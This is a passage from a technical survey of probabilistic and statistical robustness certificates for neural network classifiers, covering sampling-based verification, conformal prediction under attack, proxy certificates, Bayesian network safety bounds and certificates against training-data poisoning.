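| CIFAR-10 with uneven lighting | 16 | 69 / 1 / 2 | 71 / 1 / 0 | 1,554 s → 409 s |
| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 15 / 3 / 6 | 21 / 3 / 0 | 1,430 s → 426 s |

PT-LiRPA declared all eight undecided problems robust, but no exact results exist to check those answers against. The answers for the two lighting problems are more believable because those problems have 16 inputs, so 350,000 samples would miss a region spanning half of each input's range only 0.5% of the time. The six TinyImageNet problems have 9,408 inputs, and the same number of samples would almost never hit such a region, so those answers depend almost entirely on the assumed tail.

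### What 99% confidence would require

The paper reports an overall confidence of at least 99%, which requires 2mδ′ to be at most 0.01. δ′ must then be below 0.000005 for a network with 1,024 neurons, and about 0.0000001 for the lighting benchmark, which has 45,000 neurons.

Such small values make the correction very large, because it is roughly proportional to 1/δ′. In the paper's test on an MNIST network with at least 1,024 neurons, PT-LiRPA lost its advantage over a worst-case verifier once δ′ fell below 0.005. Reaching 99% overall confidence would require a correction about a thousand times larger than the one at 0.005. At δ′ = 0.005, 2mδ′ is above 10, so the theorem provides no guarantee. The reported gains are therefore hard to reconcile with the reported confidence, unless the 99% applies to each neuron separately. The stated confidence also covers only one set of ranges, but every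 split adds new ranges that must also be correct.

The extrapolation can fail even for a neuron without any spike. Suppose a neuron adds up 784 pixel changes, each drawn uniformly from [−r, r]. Its true minimum, at one corner of the ball, is −784r. The sum has a standard deviation of about 16r, so the smallest of 350,000 samples will be around −75r, less than a tenth of the way to the true minimum. Ten times as many samples would reach only about −82r, so sampled ranges can look stable long before they are accurate.

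The correction would have to be more than nine times the smallest sampled value to reach the true minimum. In the paper's MNIST experiments with 350,000 samples and δ′ = 0.01, the correction averaged between 4% and 10% of that value. The neuron satisfies the theorem's tail condition, but the limiting law describes only values close to the corner, where no sample lands.

For a neuron in the first layer, a verifier can calculate the exact range instead. This shortcut doesn't work for deeper neurons, but errors in their ranges don't always make the final answer wrong. Marzari and colleagues were able to compute exact output ranges for one MNIST image, and PT-LiRPA's ranges contained them for all ten classes. The straight lines that bound each neuron are usually loose enough to absorb some error. Narrower ranges tighten the bounds by bringing these lines closer together, which also reduces this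 safety margin.

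## Guarantees that hold for most future inputs

The methods in the previous section sample points inside a single ball and try to draw a conclusion about all of them. A more natural use of sampling is to leave each ball to a worst-case method and to sample the inputs instead. The guarantee then has the form

Pr[for all x′ in B(X, r): h(x′) = h(X)] ≥ 1 − ε,

where X is a future input. The attacker may know the whole network and pick the worst perturbation of each input, but does not choose which inputs arrive. Medical scans are an example. An attacker might tamper with the files, but illness determines which patients need a scan. (Total statistical robustness also averages over inputs, but pairs each one with a random perturbation.)

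The simplest guarantee of this kind comes from counting how many sampled inputs a sound verifier certifies. If it certifies 700 of 1,000 independently drawn images, Hoeffding's inequality shows with 99.9% confidence that it would certify at least 64% of all images from the same source. Missing a rare vulnerable image does not invalidate this guarantee, because it does not require every image to be safe. However, the count does not identify which future images are safe, and running a verifier on each of them may be too slow.

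### Exchangeable data and marginal guarantees

Inputs X₁, …, Xₙ₊₁ are exchangeable if every reordering has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are also exchangeable, even though they are not independent (an ace dealt early makes later aces less likely). Successive video frames are not exchangeable, because neighbouring frames resemble each other. Training images and new images are also not exchangeable once a network has learned from the training images, so an assessor has to hold some data back from training.

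If an assessor scores n held-out inputs and one new input with the same formula, the new score is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks. This holds for every input distribution and every network, so the assessor doesn't have to model either.

Guarantees that rely on this fact are usually marginal, meaning the probability averages over everything random, including the future input and the held-back sample.

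### Covering every likely region with an ε-net

Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, relate an input's robustness to the network's confidence, measured by the softmax probability of the top class. Ideally, no input with confidence of at least κ would have an adversarial example within a distance ρ. Proving this for all inputs is intractable for large networks, so they prove it for most inputs, and for all pairs (ρ, κ) at once.

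Their method reduces each input, whatever its size, to a point in a plane whose coordinates are the input's confidence and its distance to the nearest adversarial example. All the counterexamples to a given pair (ρ, κ) lie in one corner of that plane, where the distance is below ρ and the confidence is at least κ. An ε-net is a sample that contains at least one point from every such corner whose probability is at least ε, so if it has no point in some corner, that corner's probability must be below ε.

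The number of draws needed depends on how complicated the family of regions is. The standard measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of points from which the regions can pick out every possible subset. For these corners it is 2. Apart from a negligible term, s independent draws form an ε-net with confidence 1 − δ/2 if

s ≥ (2 / (ε ln 2)) · (ln(2/δ) + 2 ln(2s)).

With ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01, this gives 989,534 draws. The number of draws does not depend on the number of pixels, classes or neurons, although these affect how much computation each draw takes to check. The clean-trials rule would need only about 53,000 draws for the same ε, but only for a single pair (ρ, κ) fixed in advance. With the additional draws, the assessor can choose the pair after seeing the results.

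The procedure is as follows:

1. Draw s inputs and record the confidence and the distance for each.
2. For each confidence level κ, let M(κ) be the smallest distance among sampled inputs with confidence κ or more.
3. Discard levels so high that too few sampled inputs reach them. For the remaining levels, at least a share p_min of all inputs has confidence κ or more, except with probability δ/2.

With confidence 1 − δ, the following then holds at every remaining level:

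Pr[distance < M(κ), given confidence ≥ κ] < ε / p_min.

Dividing by p_min turns a statement about all inputs into one about confident inputs. With p_min = 0.01, the bound is 1%.

The value of M at a new input's confidence is not a pointwise guarantee for that input, because the inequality covers all inputs at or above a confidence level, and the exceptions could cluster just above that level. Blohm and colleagues also show that the chance of a random input's distance falling below the value of M at its own confidence is less than ε times the number of steps in M. M had at most 60 steps in their experiments, so this bound is at most 0.6% at ε = 0.0001.

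### The check on each point

The method needs a local robustness check, which the paper calls an oracle, and the certificate is sound only if that check is. One of the two oracles Blohm and colleagues used was auto_LiRPA, a bound-propagation tool that gives a distance within which the network is certainly robust. It is slow, so they relaxed ε to 0.0025 and p_min to 0.05, which cut the sample to 31,635 images and raised the bound to 5%. The computation took about eight minutes for a small MNIST network and four hours for one with 1.7 million parameters.

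The other check was projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that repeatedly nudges an input in the direction that most increases the network's error. It was run with the full 989,534 samples, on networks of up to 9.5 million parameters. An attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, because it may miss a closer adversarial example. With PGD as the check, the guarantee therefore covers only how often this attack, run with these settings, will find an adversarial example close to a future input.

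A certifier who can only query the network may have no sound way to check its robustness. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) studies this problem for classifiers that divide the plane with a straight line. If the attacker's region is an ℓ1 ball, which is a diamond in two dimensions, querying the input and the four corners shows whether the line crosses it. If the region is a disc, no finite number of queries is enough, because a line can always cut off a sliver that contains none of the queried points.

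Allowing some tolerance solves this. Querying the 23 corners of a polygon that fits between the two circles is enough to tell "robust at radius 1" from "vulnerable at radius 1.01". But tolerance does not help when a classifier gives a different answer at one unknown point, because any finite set of queries can miss that point. Ashtiani and colleagues prove this for a class of classifiers that is among the simplest by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis measure, so classifiers that are easy to learn are not necessarily easy to certify.

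### How a small shift weakens the guarantee

Blohm and colleagues tested their bounds on 10,000 fresh images per dataset, in 230 runs on 40 networks. In 211 runs, the share of test images that violated the bound stayed within the limit at every confidence level. The other 19 runs exceeded the limit at one or more levels, compared with the two or three expected at δ = 0.01. Some of these failures may be due to noise in the test, since the most confident group in the PGD runs contains only about 130 test images, and two violations are enough to exceed 1%. Blohm and colleagues also suggest that some data splits were unrepresentative.

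The theorem requires independent draws from the true distribution of inputs, which Blohm and colleagues did not have in their experiments. They instead added Gaussian noise to held-out images. For CIFAR-10 they had about 10,000 held-out images, so they used each one nearly a hundred times with different noise. They acknowledge that this weakens the guarantee and prove a theorem about how much.

Let Λ be the total variation distance between the sampled distribution and the true one, which is the largest difference in the probability that the two give to any event. The bound then becomes

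(ε + Λ) / (p_min − Λ).

The numerator grows because a region of counterexamples could be more likely than estimated from the sample, and the denominator shrinks because confident inputs could be rarer. With ε = 0.0001, p_min = 0.01 and Λ = 0.001, the bound is 0.0011/0.009, or about 12%, up from 1% at Λ = 0. At Λ = 0.005 the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Most of the increase comes from dividing by p_min. Without the division, a shift of 0.001 would only raise the failure rate among all inputs from 0.01% to 0.11%.

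In these experiments, Λ was probably far above 0.005. MNIST digits have plain black backgrounds, so anyone can tell a noisy copy from an original, which puts the distance between the two distributions close to 1. The proof depends only on how far the pairs of confidence and distance shift, which may be much less. Nobody has measured that shift, so although the 211 successes are encouraging evidence about these networks, the theorem does not explain them.

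Another obstacle to using M in deployment is that its guarantee applies to clean inputs, whereas a system under attack receives perturbed ones. The attacker may have raised the network's confidence as well as changed its answer, in which case the value of M at that confidence gives no information about the original input.

### Conformal prediction under attack

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of a single one, and guarantees that the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − ε. (The literature writes α for ε.) Suppose ε is 0.1 and the user has 99 labelled images for calibration. The user records the probability that the network gives to each image's true label, and sets a threshold q at the tenth-lowest of these scores. For a new image, the set contains every label with a score of at least q. The true label is missing only if its score is among the ten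 lowest of all 100, which has a probability of at most 10% under exchangeability.

The 90% coverage is an average over calibration sets and images. Coverage varies from one set of 99 calibration images to another, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points.

An attack breaks the guarantee because the perturbed image is no longer exchangeable with the clean calibration images. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, report that even imperceptible perturbations reduce coverage drastically. Robust versions enlarge the set C so that

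Pr[for all x′ in B(X, r): the true label is in C(x′)] ≥ 1 − ε.

Most of these methods rely on a bound on how far an attack can move a label's score. The defender includes a label if its score could have been at least q at some point within r of the received image. The clean image is one such point, so if the true label's score there is at least q, the prediction set for the attacked image also contains that label.

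Smoothing provides such a bound for any network. The earliest such method, RSCP, uses a label's average score under Gaussian noise, which an attack of size r can change by at most a known amount. An average of p can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ), by the half-space argument from the smoothing theorem. With σ = 0.5, r = 0.25 and q = 0.30, the defender has to accept every label that averages 0.153 or more on the attacked image, so the sets get larger. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports that a revised version, RSCP+, was needed to make the guarantee certified.

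Averages take many runs of the network to estimate. BinCP, a later method, needs around 70 to 110 noisy copies per image. Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce this to one by certifying the coverage probability instead of the scores. Their method, RCP1, adds noise once to each calibration image and once to the received image, then applies ordinary conformal prediction. For a given image, the chance that the set contains the true label is itself the average of a yes-or-no function under Gaussian noise, so the smoothing bound applies to it directly. If coverage is 1 − ε′ without an attack, it is at least

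Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − ε′) − r/σ)

under attack. The bound survives averaging over images because it is a convex function of the coverage, so by Jensen's inequality its average is at least its value at the average coverage. To guarantee 90% under attacks of size σ/2, the defender calibrates for 96.3%.

RCP1's sets are similar in size to BinCP's, but its guarantee is slightly different. It holds on average over the noise, so the defender must draw fresh noise for each query, as in ordinary smoothing.

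VRCP uses verifiers to bound the scores without any noise, but Zargarbashi and colleagues note that verifiers limit it to simpler models and small radii. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses networks whose design caps how fast their outputs can change, so the bound takes little computation. The paper also calculates how much coverage ordinary conformal prediction can lose, for all attack sizes at once. A user can then keep the small prediction sets that method gives and know how far the guarantee has weakened.

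Another method assumes random perturbations. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes it as "quantile-of-quantiles". Roughly, it takes a low quantile of each image's scores over random perturbations, then a quantile of those results across images. The prediction sets are smaller because they only need to cover most perturbations. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who picks the perturbation, although *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) lists the method among those that certify coverage under adversarial perturbations.

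The intrusion-detection paper instead proposes calculating the score from a representation of the network traffic that the attacker's permitted changes do not affect. The attacked and clean inputs then have identical scores, so coverage does not fall. This requires knowing exactly what the attacker can change, which is easier for traffic records than for photographs.

All these methods guarantee that a set of labels contains the true one. They don't guarantee that the network's answer stays the same, and a set that meets the guarantee can be too large to be useful, for example if it has 50 labels.

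### Proxy certificates

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) applies the one-sample idea to certificates for single answers. In the paper's ImageNet experiments with ResNet-50, randomized smoothing takes 2,000 runs of the network per image, 50 to choose the label and 1,950 to certify it. To reduce this computation, the paper replaces the certification step with a test called the proxy, which approves an answer if the network gives it a score above λ on a single noisy copy of the image.

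The proxy is not sound, so it can approve an answer that the attack has changed. The method guarantees that these false approvals happen on at most a fraction ε of future inputs, even if the attacker perturbs every one of them.

Calibration uses a few hundred unlabelled images:

1. Run the full smoothing certificate on each clean image at radius r, and mark the images that it does not certify.
2. Add noise once to each image and record the network's score for the predicted class.
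3. For each possible λ, count the marked images that the proxy would approve, add one, and divide by n + 1.
4. Choose the smallest λ for which the result is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) − r/σ).

In deployment, the system labels an input by a vote over 50 noisy copies of it and sends one more copy to the proxy. If the proxy rejects the label, the system either abstains or falls back on the full certificate.

The proof depends on distinguishing the clean image from the received image. An attack can change the answer only if the full certificate would not certify the clean image. The attacker cannot affect this condition, because it depends on the clean image, which is exchangeable with the calibration images. The attacker can only raise the probability that the proxy approves, and the smoothing bound limits that increase. The stricter target in step 4 allows for the largest possible increase.

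For ε = 5%, r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the target is 2.7%. With 400 calibration images, the proxy may approve at most nine marked ones.

The proof assumes that the attacker does not know the noise in advance and that the full certificate is correct. Smoothing certificates have a small chance of error, which raises the 5% to at most 5.1%. The theorem also does not seem to fully cover the system in the experiments. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier's true majority label, but the deployed system takes its label from only 50 copies. If an attack brings the vote close to a tie, those 50 copies can give the wrong label even for a certified image, and the proof does not count these errors.

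The table shows the trade-off on ImageNet with ResNet-50, for σ = 0.5 and ε = 5%. False approvals are clean images that the proxy approved but the full certificate did not.

| Radius | Certified by smoothing (2,000 runs) | Approved by proxy alone (51 runs) | False approvals | Average runs with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.8% | 72.9% | 4.2% | 523 |
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 2.3% | 829 |
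| 0.25 | 64.9% | 46.3% | 1.3% | 1,042 |
| 0.50 | 54.7% | 29.0% | 0.3% | 1,512 |

(The fallback costs rest on slightly different rejection rates from those in the third column.)

At a radius of 0.14, the proxy alone takes 39 times less computation than smoothing and approves four fifths as many images. The paper's headline figure of 1,950 times does not count the 50 runs for the label. With the fallback, the system approves 72.35% of images, slightly more than full smoothing. But the extra 2.29 percentage points are the false approvals, so they add no proven robustness.

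At radius 0.14, the proxy approved the correct answer for 48.5% of images, while the best deterministic method in the paper's comparison reached 41.2% with a single run per image. However, the deterministic method uses a different architecture and gives a pointwise guarantee.

The proxy's performance drops quickly as the radius grows, and at r = 0.75 it approved nothing. Zargarbashi and colleagues attribute this to the severity of the perturbation, but the size of the calibration set explains it just as well. The target at that radius is 0.083%, and because step 3 adds one to the count, even a perfect proxy needs about 1,200 calibration images to meet it, while they used 200 to 500.

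Calibration works better when it runs the network on 20,000 noisy copies of each image instead of one, which avoids the loss from Jensen's inequality. With a larger vision transformer, this raised the share approved from 37.5% to 49.8% at r = 0.5, and from zero to 38.9% at r = 0.75. Calibrating on 400 images takes eight million runs. The full certificate would need as many for 800 images, at the 10,000 runs per image that the paper used for this model. Calibration happens only once, so a busy system would soon save that much computation.

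The guarantee held on CIFAR-10 images attacked with a version of PGD designed to defeat smoothing. At r = 0.25, the false-approval rate was 0.26%, well below the 5% limit. Real attacks do less damage than the proof allows for, since many images without a certificate still resist attack.

### Moving the whole distribution

All the guarantees so far set the same limit on the perturbation of every input. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) instead limits the average perturbation across the distribution. Let P₀ be the distribution of clean inputs, and let c(z, z₀) measure the size of the change from z₀ to z, such as the squared ℓ2 distance. The Wasserstein distance between P₀ and a distribution P is the smallest average c over all ways of turning P₀ into P. The attacker may choose any P within a distance ρ of P₀.

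With ρ = 0.01, the attacker could move every input by 0.1, 1% of the inputs by 1, or one input in 10,000 by 10. An attacker limited to a squared distance of ρ on each input can do only the first of these, so a bound on the average loss under the Wasserstein attacker also holds for the usual per-input attacker.

Searching over all distributions sounds hopeless, but a duality theorem reduces it to a separate search for each input. For a loss function ℓ, the worst average loss is the minimum over γ ≥ 0 of

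γρ + E[φ(Z)], where φ(z₀) = max over z of {ℓ(z) − γ·c(z, z₀)}.

The attacker may move an input any distance, but γ is subtracted from the loss for each unit of cost. If ℓ is linear with slope 2 and ρ = 0.01, the best value of γ is 10, and the worst average loss is 0.2 above the clean average. The attacker achieves this by moving every input by 0.1.

For a neural network, finding φ exactly is generally as hard as worst-case verification. Sinha and colleagues avoid this by using smooth networks and a large penalty γ. If the gradient of the loss changes slowly enough compared with γ, the expression in curly brackets has a single peak, which gradient ascent can find. A large γ corresponds to a small budget, so the method certifies only small to moderate robustness. It also excludes ReLUs, whose kinks violate the smoothness condition. In their MNIST experiment, the condition held for 98% of training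 images. For the rest, gradient ascent may stop below the true peak, which could make the calculated bound too low.

The certificate must also include a term for sampling error, since only a finite sample from P₀ is available. The paper's term holds for all possible network weights at once and grows with the number of weights. Sinha and colleagues concede that it may be too large for security-critical uses, and their plots of the certificate omit it. An assessor with fresh test data could obtain a much smaller term. For a fixed network and a fixed γ, Hoeffding's inequality applies to φ, and with 10,000 examples the error is at most 1.9% of the largest possible loss at 99.9% confidence.

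The result is a bound on average loss, which is less informative than a bound on errors. With the usual cross-entropy loss, every misclassified input contributes at least ln 2, or about 0.69, because the true class has a probability of at most one half. If the average loss under attack is 0.1, up to 14% of inputs could therefore be misclassified, and the bound does not show which ones.

### Who bears the failures

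Error rates can differ greatly between groups even when a marginal guarantee holds. In the proxy experiments on CIFAR-10 with r = 0.12 and ε = 5%, the proxy falsely approved 2.1% of dogs and 3.5% of trucks. The classes rank differently when the error rate is computed only over approved images, which are the ones a user relies on. About 12% of the approvals for cats and deer were false, compared with 4% for ships. The proxy approves few cats and deer, so false approvals make up a larger share of the total for those classes.

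On ImageNet at the same radius, the 100 classes with the most false approvals had a rate of 4.3%, while the 100 with the fewest had none. Zargarbashi and colleagues measured these rates on clean images. Under the smoothing bound, an attack could raise the 4.3% to as much as 7%, which is above the 5% limit that the certificate guarantees on average. Choosing the extreme classes after seeing the results exaggerates the gap, but the guarantee allows a gap of this size or larger.

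The standard remedy is to calibrate each group separately, which takes much more data. At r = 0.25 and ε = 5%, the proxy needs at least 62 calibration images before it can approve anything. Separate thresholds for the 1,000 ImageNet classes would take at least 62,000 images, or at least 244,000 at r = 0.5. Small groups are the least likely to have enough data, and calibrating for a group requires identifying it first.

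An unlucky calibration set can also raise the false-approval rate for everyone. In 500 repetitions on CIFAR-10 with 100 calibration images and no attack, the rate averaged 5.0%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points. A company that calibrates once and then deploys the system could easily have a false-approval rate of 7%. With 500 calibration images, the standard deviation fell to 0.9 points.

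Individuals are at greatest risk when an attacker can choose the target. If a face-recognition system is vulnerable on 1% of its users' photographs, an attacker can impersonate one of those users every day by exploiting the same weakness. The system still meets its guarantee that at most 1% of photographs are vulnerable, because that user is counted only once among all the others. Drawing fresh noise for each submission does not remove the problem, since the attacker can resubmit an attacked image until the proxy approves it.

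The assumption about inputs fails for spam, malware and network intrusions, because the attacker writes the original message or program as well as the perturbation. The attacker can discard drafts until one falls among the inputs that the guarantee does not cover.

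## Guarantees over random weights and random training

The certificates so far apply to networks with fixed weights, but weights can also be random. Some designers deliberately keep a distribution of networks instead of a single one. Ordinary training is also random, because it starts from random weights and takes the data in a random order. In either case, a certificate can bound the probability that the resulting network is robust.

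### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian neural network is an ordinary network with a probability distribution over its weights. The designer starts from a prior p(w), usually Gaussian, which describes plausible weights before training. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the training data D to give the posterior,

p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) · p(w),

which favours weights that explain the data well. Networks drawn from the posterior tend to disagree where the data leave room for doubt, and designers use this disagreement as a measure of uncertainty.

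Let T be a region of inputs, such as a norm ball around a photograph, and let S be the set of safe outputs. The probability that a drawn network is safe on the whole region is

P_safe = Pr[for all x′ in T: f_w(x′) is in S], with w drawn from the posterior.

The "for all" condition is inside the probability, so the attacker may study the sampled network before choosing x′. Checking this condition is NP-complete even for one fixed w, so researchers estimate or bound P_safe instead of computing it exactly.

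### Sampling networks and verifying each one

Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, repeatedly draw a network from the posterior and run a deterministic verifier on it. Each network passes or fails, so standard bounds for estimating a proportion apply to P_safe, the probability that a drawn network passes. Estimating P_safe to within 7.5 percentage points at 92.5% confidence takes at most 292 draws, and fewer if P_safe is close to 0 or 1. If all 292 networks passed, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on P_safe would be 97.7% at 99.9% confidence.

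Each draw needs a full verification, which limited the experiments. Cardelli and colleagues verified a network that tells ones from sevens and has 512 hidden neurons, and they let the perturbation change only one small feature of each image. For classifying all ten digits, and for a traffic-sign network with 4.3 million parameters, they replaced the verifier with standard attacks. Attacks can miss adversarial examples, so those estimates of robustness can be too high however many networks they draw.

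### Bounding boxes of weights

Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, verify whole boxes of weights instead of single networks:

1. Draw a weight vector from the posterior and place a box around it, wider for weights that vary more.
2. Propagate the box of weights and the input region T through the network together, bounding every possible output.
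3. Keep the box if all those outputs are in S.
4. After many draws, merge the boxes that overlap and add up the posterior probabilities of the results.

If the weights are independent Gaussians with means μⱼ and standard deviations σⱼ, a box with sides [lⱼ, uⱼ] has probability

∏ⱼ [Φ((uⱼ − μⱼ)/σⱼ) − Φ((lⱼ − μⱼ)/σⱼ)].

The total is a lower bound on P_safe with no sampling error, so an unlucky set of draws can loosen the bound but cannot make it false.

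For a collision-avoidance network with four inputs and 512 hidden neurons, the method gave lower bounds between 0.970 and 0.9999 on four safety properties, in 26 to 136 seconds. Tighter linear bounds raised the lowest figure to 0.980 but took about five times as long. On MNIST, with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, the bound was above 0.9 for more than half of 100 test images. With two layers of 512 neurons, the bound was within 5% of an estimate from 500 sampled networks.

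The MNIST results for two-layer networks cover an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about a quarter of the smallest brightness change that an ordinary image file can store.

The product formula helps explain why larger radii are difficult. A digit classifier with two layers of 512 neurons has about 670,000 weights. To hold 90% of the probability, a box centred on their means must extend 5.2 standard deviations either side in every weight. A box that extends only three holds about 10⁻⁷⁸⁷ of it. The verifier therefore has to prove safety for a very wide box, which includes networks whose weights are all extreme at once.

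Choosing the boxes better can help. Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, note that a fixed box size suits only some inputs. Their first algorithm enlarges each safe box until verification fails. Their second also uses the network's gradient to stretch the box further in directions that do not threaten safety.

One of their toy examples has two weights, each with a standard normal distribution, and outputs max(0, w₂·max(0, w₁)). Outputs up to 1 are safe. The box from −1 to 1 in both weights is safe and holds 47% of the probability, so P_safe is at least 47%. Lowering either weight never makes a safe output unsafe, so stretching the box in those directions raises this lower bound to as much as 71%. The true value is about 95%. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the two algorithms gave bounds up to 40% tighter than the fixed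 boxes.

### Robust networks and robust averages

Many Bayesian systems average the class probabilities over the posterior and return the class with the highest average, instead of answering with a single drawn network. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) calls a system decision-robust if this answer stays the same throughout T. To certify this, the paper divides the weight space into boxes, bounds each class probability over each box and all of T, and averages the bounds, weighted by each box's posterior probability.

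The method was applied to a convolutional network with 471,000 parameters that distinguishes speed-limit signs from warning signs. For one speed-limit sign, the averaged probability of the right class was at least 0.81 for every image in the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255 around it. The method can also certify that the network stays uncertain. For a nonsense sign, the averaged probability of either class could not exceed 0.75 anywhere in the ball, so an attacker restricted to the ball could not make the system confident in either class.

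A high P_safe does not guarantee that the networks' average prediction is robust. Suppose there are two classes, and 90% of the networks give the correct class a probability of 0.51 throughout the ball, while the other 10% give it almost zero at the same point x′ in the ball. P_safe is then 0.9, but the correct class's average probability at x′ is about 0.46, so the system misclassifies x′. If the system took a majority vote instead, any P_safe above one half would be enough.

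The average can also be robust when P_safe is zero. In the earlier example of a hundred networks with separate weak spots, every network is vulnerable, but no single perturbation fools more than one, so the average hardly changes if the other 99 are confident.

### Whether the attacker sees the draw

The 2020 paper by Wicker and colleagues relates P_safe to the risk from an attacker who has to act before the draw:

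P_safe ≤ the smallest value, over all x′ in T, of Pr[f_w(x′) is in S].

The right side is the chance of a safe answer when the attacker knows the posterior but not the drawn weights. The relevant side depends on how the system uses the posterior. If a company draws one network and ships it, attackers can study that network, so P_safe is the relevant figure before the draw. After the draw, the company can run a verifier on that network and no longer needs a probability.

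If the system draws a new network for each query, the right side applies to each attempt, but an attacker can keep resubmitting the same image. If the system averages over networks, the decision certificate covers the exact posterior average, but software averages only a limited number of draws. As in smoothing, the system also needs fresh draws for each query.

### The approximate posterior

Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a realistic network, so designers approximate it. Variational inference fits a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian. Monte Carlo dropout switches neurons off at random. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo generates samples by simulating a moving particle, and their distribution approaches the true posterior only as the simulation gets longer.

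The certificates hold for the approximation that the assessor used. They remain valid for a deployed system that draws its weights from the same approximation, but the probability may not reflect what the data support. An approximation that is too narrow can overstate or understate P_safe. If it is concentrated on a single network, P_safe can only be 0 or 1.

Cardelli and colleagues found signs of this when they compared the three methods, which produced networks with similar accuracy but different robustness. With Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the estimated probability of being robust fell smoothly as the input region grew. With dropout, it dropped abruptly from 1 to 0, as it would for a deterministic network. Cardelli and colleagues suggest that dropout underestimates the uncertainty under attack.

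### Do Bayesian networks resist attacks?

Some researchers hoped that Bayesian networks would be robust without any special defence, because adversarial examples ought to look unfamiliar and so produce high uncertainty. In early experiments, high uncertainty did reveal many attacks. But in 2018 Grosse and colleagues showed that an attacker can search for examples that the network misclassifies with low uncertainty. Cardelli and colleagues reply that such experiments build the examples on a deterministic network and add uncertainty only at prediction time, so the results do not show how a Bayesian network behaves under attack.

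Wicker and colleagues cite two further results in favour of Bayesian networks. Those trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo tend to resist attacks better than their deterministic counterparts, and Bayesian networks have been proved to resist gradient-based attacks if they are infinitely wide, have infinite data and are trained perfectly. Wicker and colleagues acknowledge that neither result shows when a particular network has no adversarial example. The proof also covers only gradient-based attacks, and CLEVER's failures showed that uninformative gradients can hide a vulnerability.

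The evidence from certificates does not settle the matter. Wicker and colleagues combined their method with adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, to get useful bounds for the traffic-sign network. The Bayesian network may not have been robust enough without such training, or the bounds may only have been too loose to show that it was.

### Training as a random process

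A poisoning attack changes the training data instead of the input, so it can affect every weight of the trained network. *Probabilistic Robustness Certificates against Adversarial Attacks* (Taheri and Zamani, 2026) certifies a poisoning radius δ. If an attacker moves each training image by at most δ in a chosen norm, the trained network's accuracy should stay above a threshold with probability at least ρ.

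They treat training as a stochastic dynamical system, meaning a state that changes step by step with some randomness. The state is the vector of weights θ, and each step computes new weights θ⁺ from θ, the poisoned data and random noise. Weights that give too low an accuracy form the unsafe set. The certificate is a barrier function B(θ, t) that meets three conditions for a training run of K steps:

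- B(θ, 0) ≤ 1 − ρ for every possible starting point θ.
- B(θ, K) ≥ 1 for every unsafe θ.
- E[B(θ⁺, t)] ≤ B(θ, t − 1) for every θ and every permitted poisoning.

The third condition means that B does not rise on average, so its average at the end of training is at most 1 − ρ. If B is also never negative, Markov's inequality implies that the probability of B being at least 1 then is at most 1 − ρ. Training therefore ends in the unsafe set with at most that probability.

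As a simple example, let d ≥ 0 measure how far poisoning has changed a network, and call the network unsafe once d reaches 1. Suppose d starts at 0 and training takes 100 steps, each of which raises d by at most 0.001 on average. The function B = d + 0.001·(100 − t), where t is the number of steps completed, meets the conditions because it adds the expected drift still to come. B starts at 0.1, so the network is safe at the end of training with probability at least 90%. Without randomness, d could not exceed 0.1 and the network would always be safe.

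The guarantee covers an attacker who adapts the poison during training, as long as the attacker cannot predict the noise in later steps. An attacker who knows the random seed can tailor the poison to the exact order of the data, in which case the average over possible orders gives little information about that run.

The noise must also depend on the past only through θ. Common training methods violate this assumption. If training goes through a shuffled dataset, images that it has already used cannot come up again until the next pass. The optimizer Adam keeps running averages of past gradients, so its next update depends on more than the current weights. Including the remaining data and the running averages in the state would fix both problems but make the state much larger.

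### A barrier learned from samples

Nobody can write down such a function for a real network, so Taheri and Zamani train a second neural network to serve as B and use the scenario approach to check it on sampled constraints. *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2025) gives detailed results for an earlier version without the stochastic condition. In that version, B must be at most 0 at the start and positive for unsafe weights, and no permitted training step may take it from 0 or below to a positive value.

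In one MNIST experiment, they trained 4,000 networks on data with different amounts of poison, labelled each as safe or unsafe by its test accuracy, and fitted the barrier to these examples. They then checked the conditions on 1,800 new samples. When the attacker could alter every training image, the method certified 90% accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.13, about 33 brightness steps. The sampled networks stayed that accurate up to a radius of 0.14.

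For backdoor attacks, which plant a hidden trigger in the training data, they also compared the method with RAB, a defence based on randomized smoothing. SVHN in the table is a dataset of house-number photographs.

| Dataset and norm | Required accuracy | Safe radius in the samples | Barrier | RAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 90% | 0.08 | 0.08 | none |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 80% | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
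| SVHN, ℓ2 | 60% | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 30% | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

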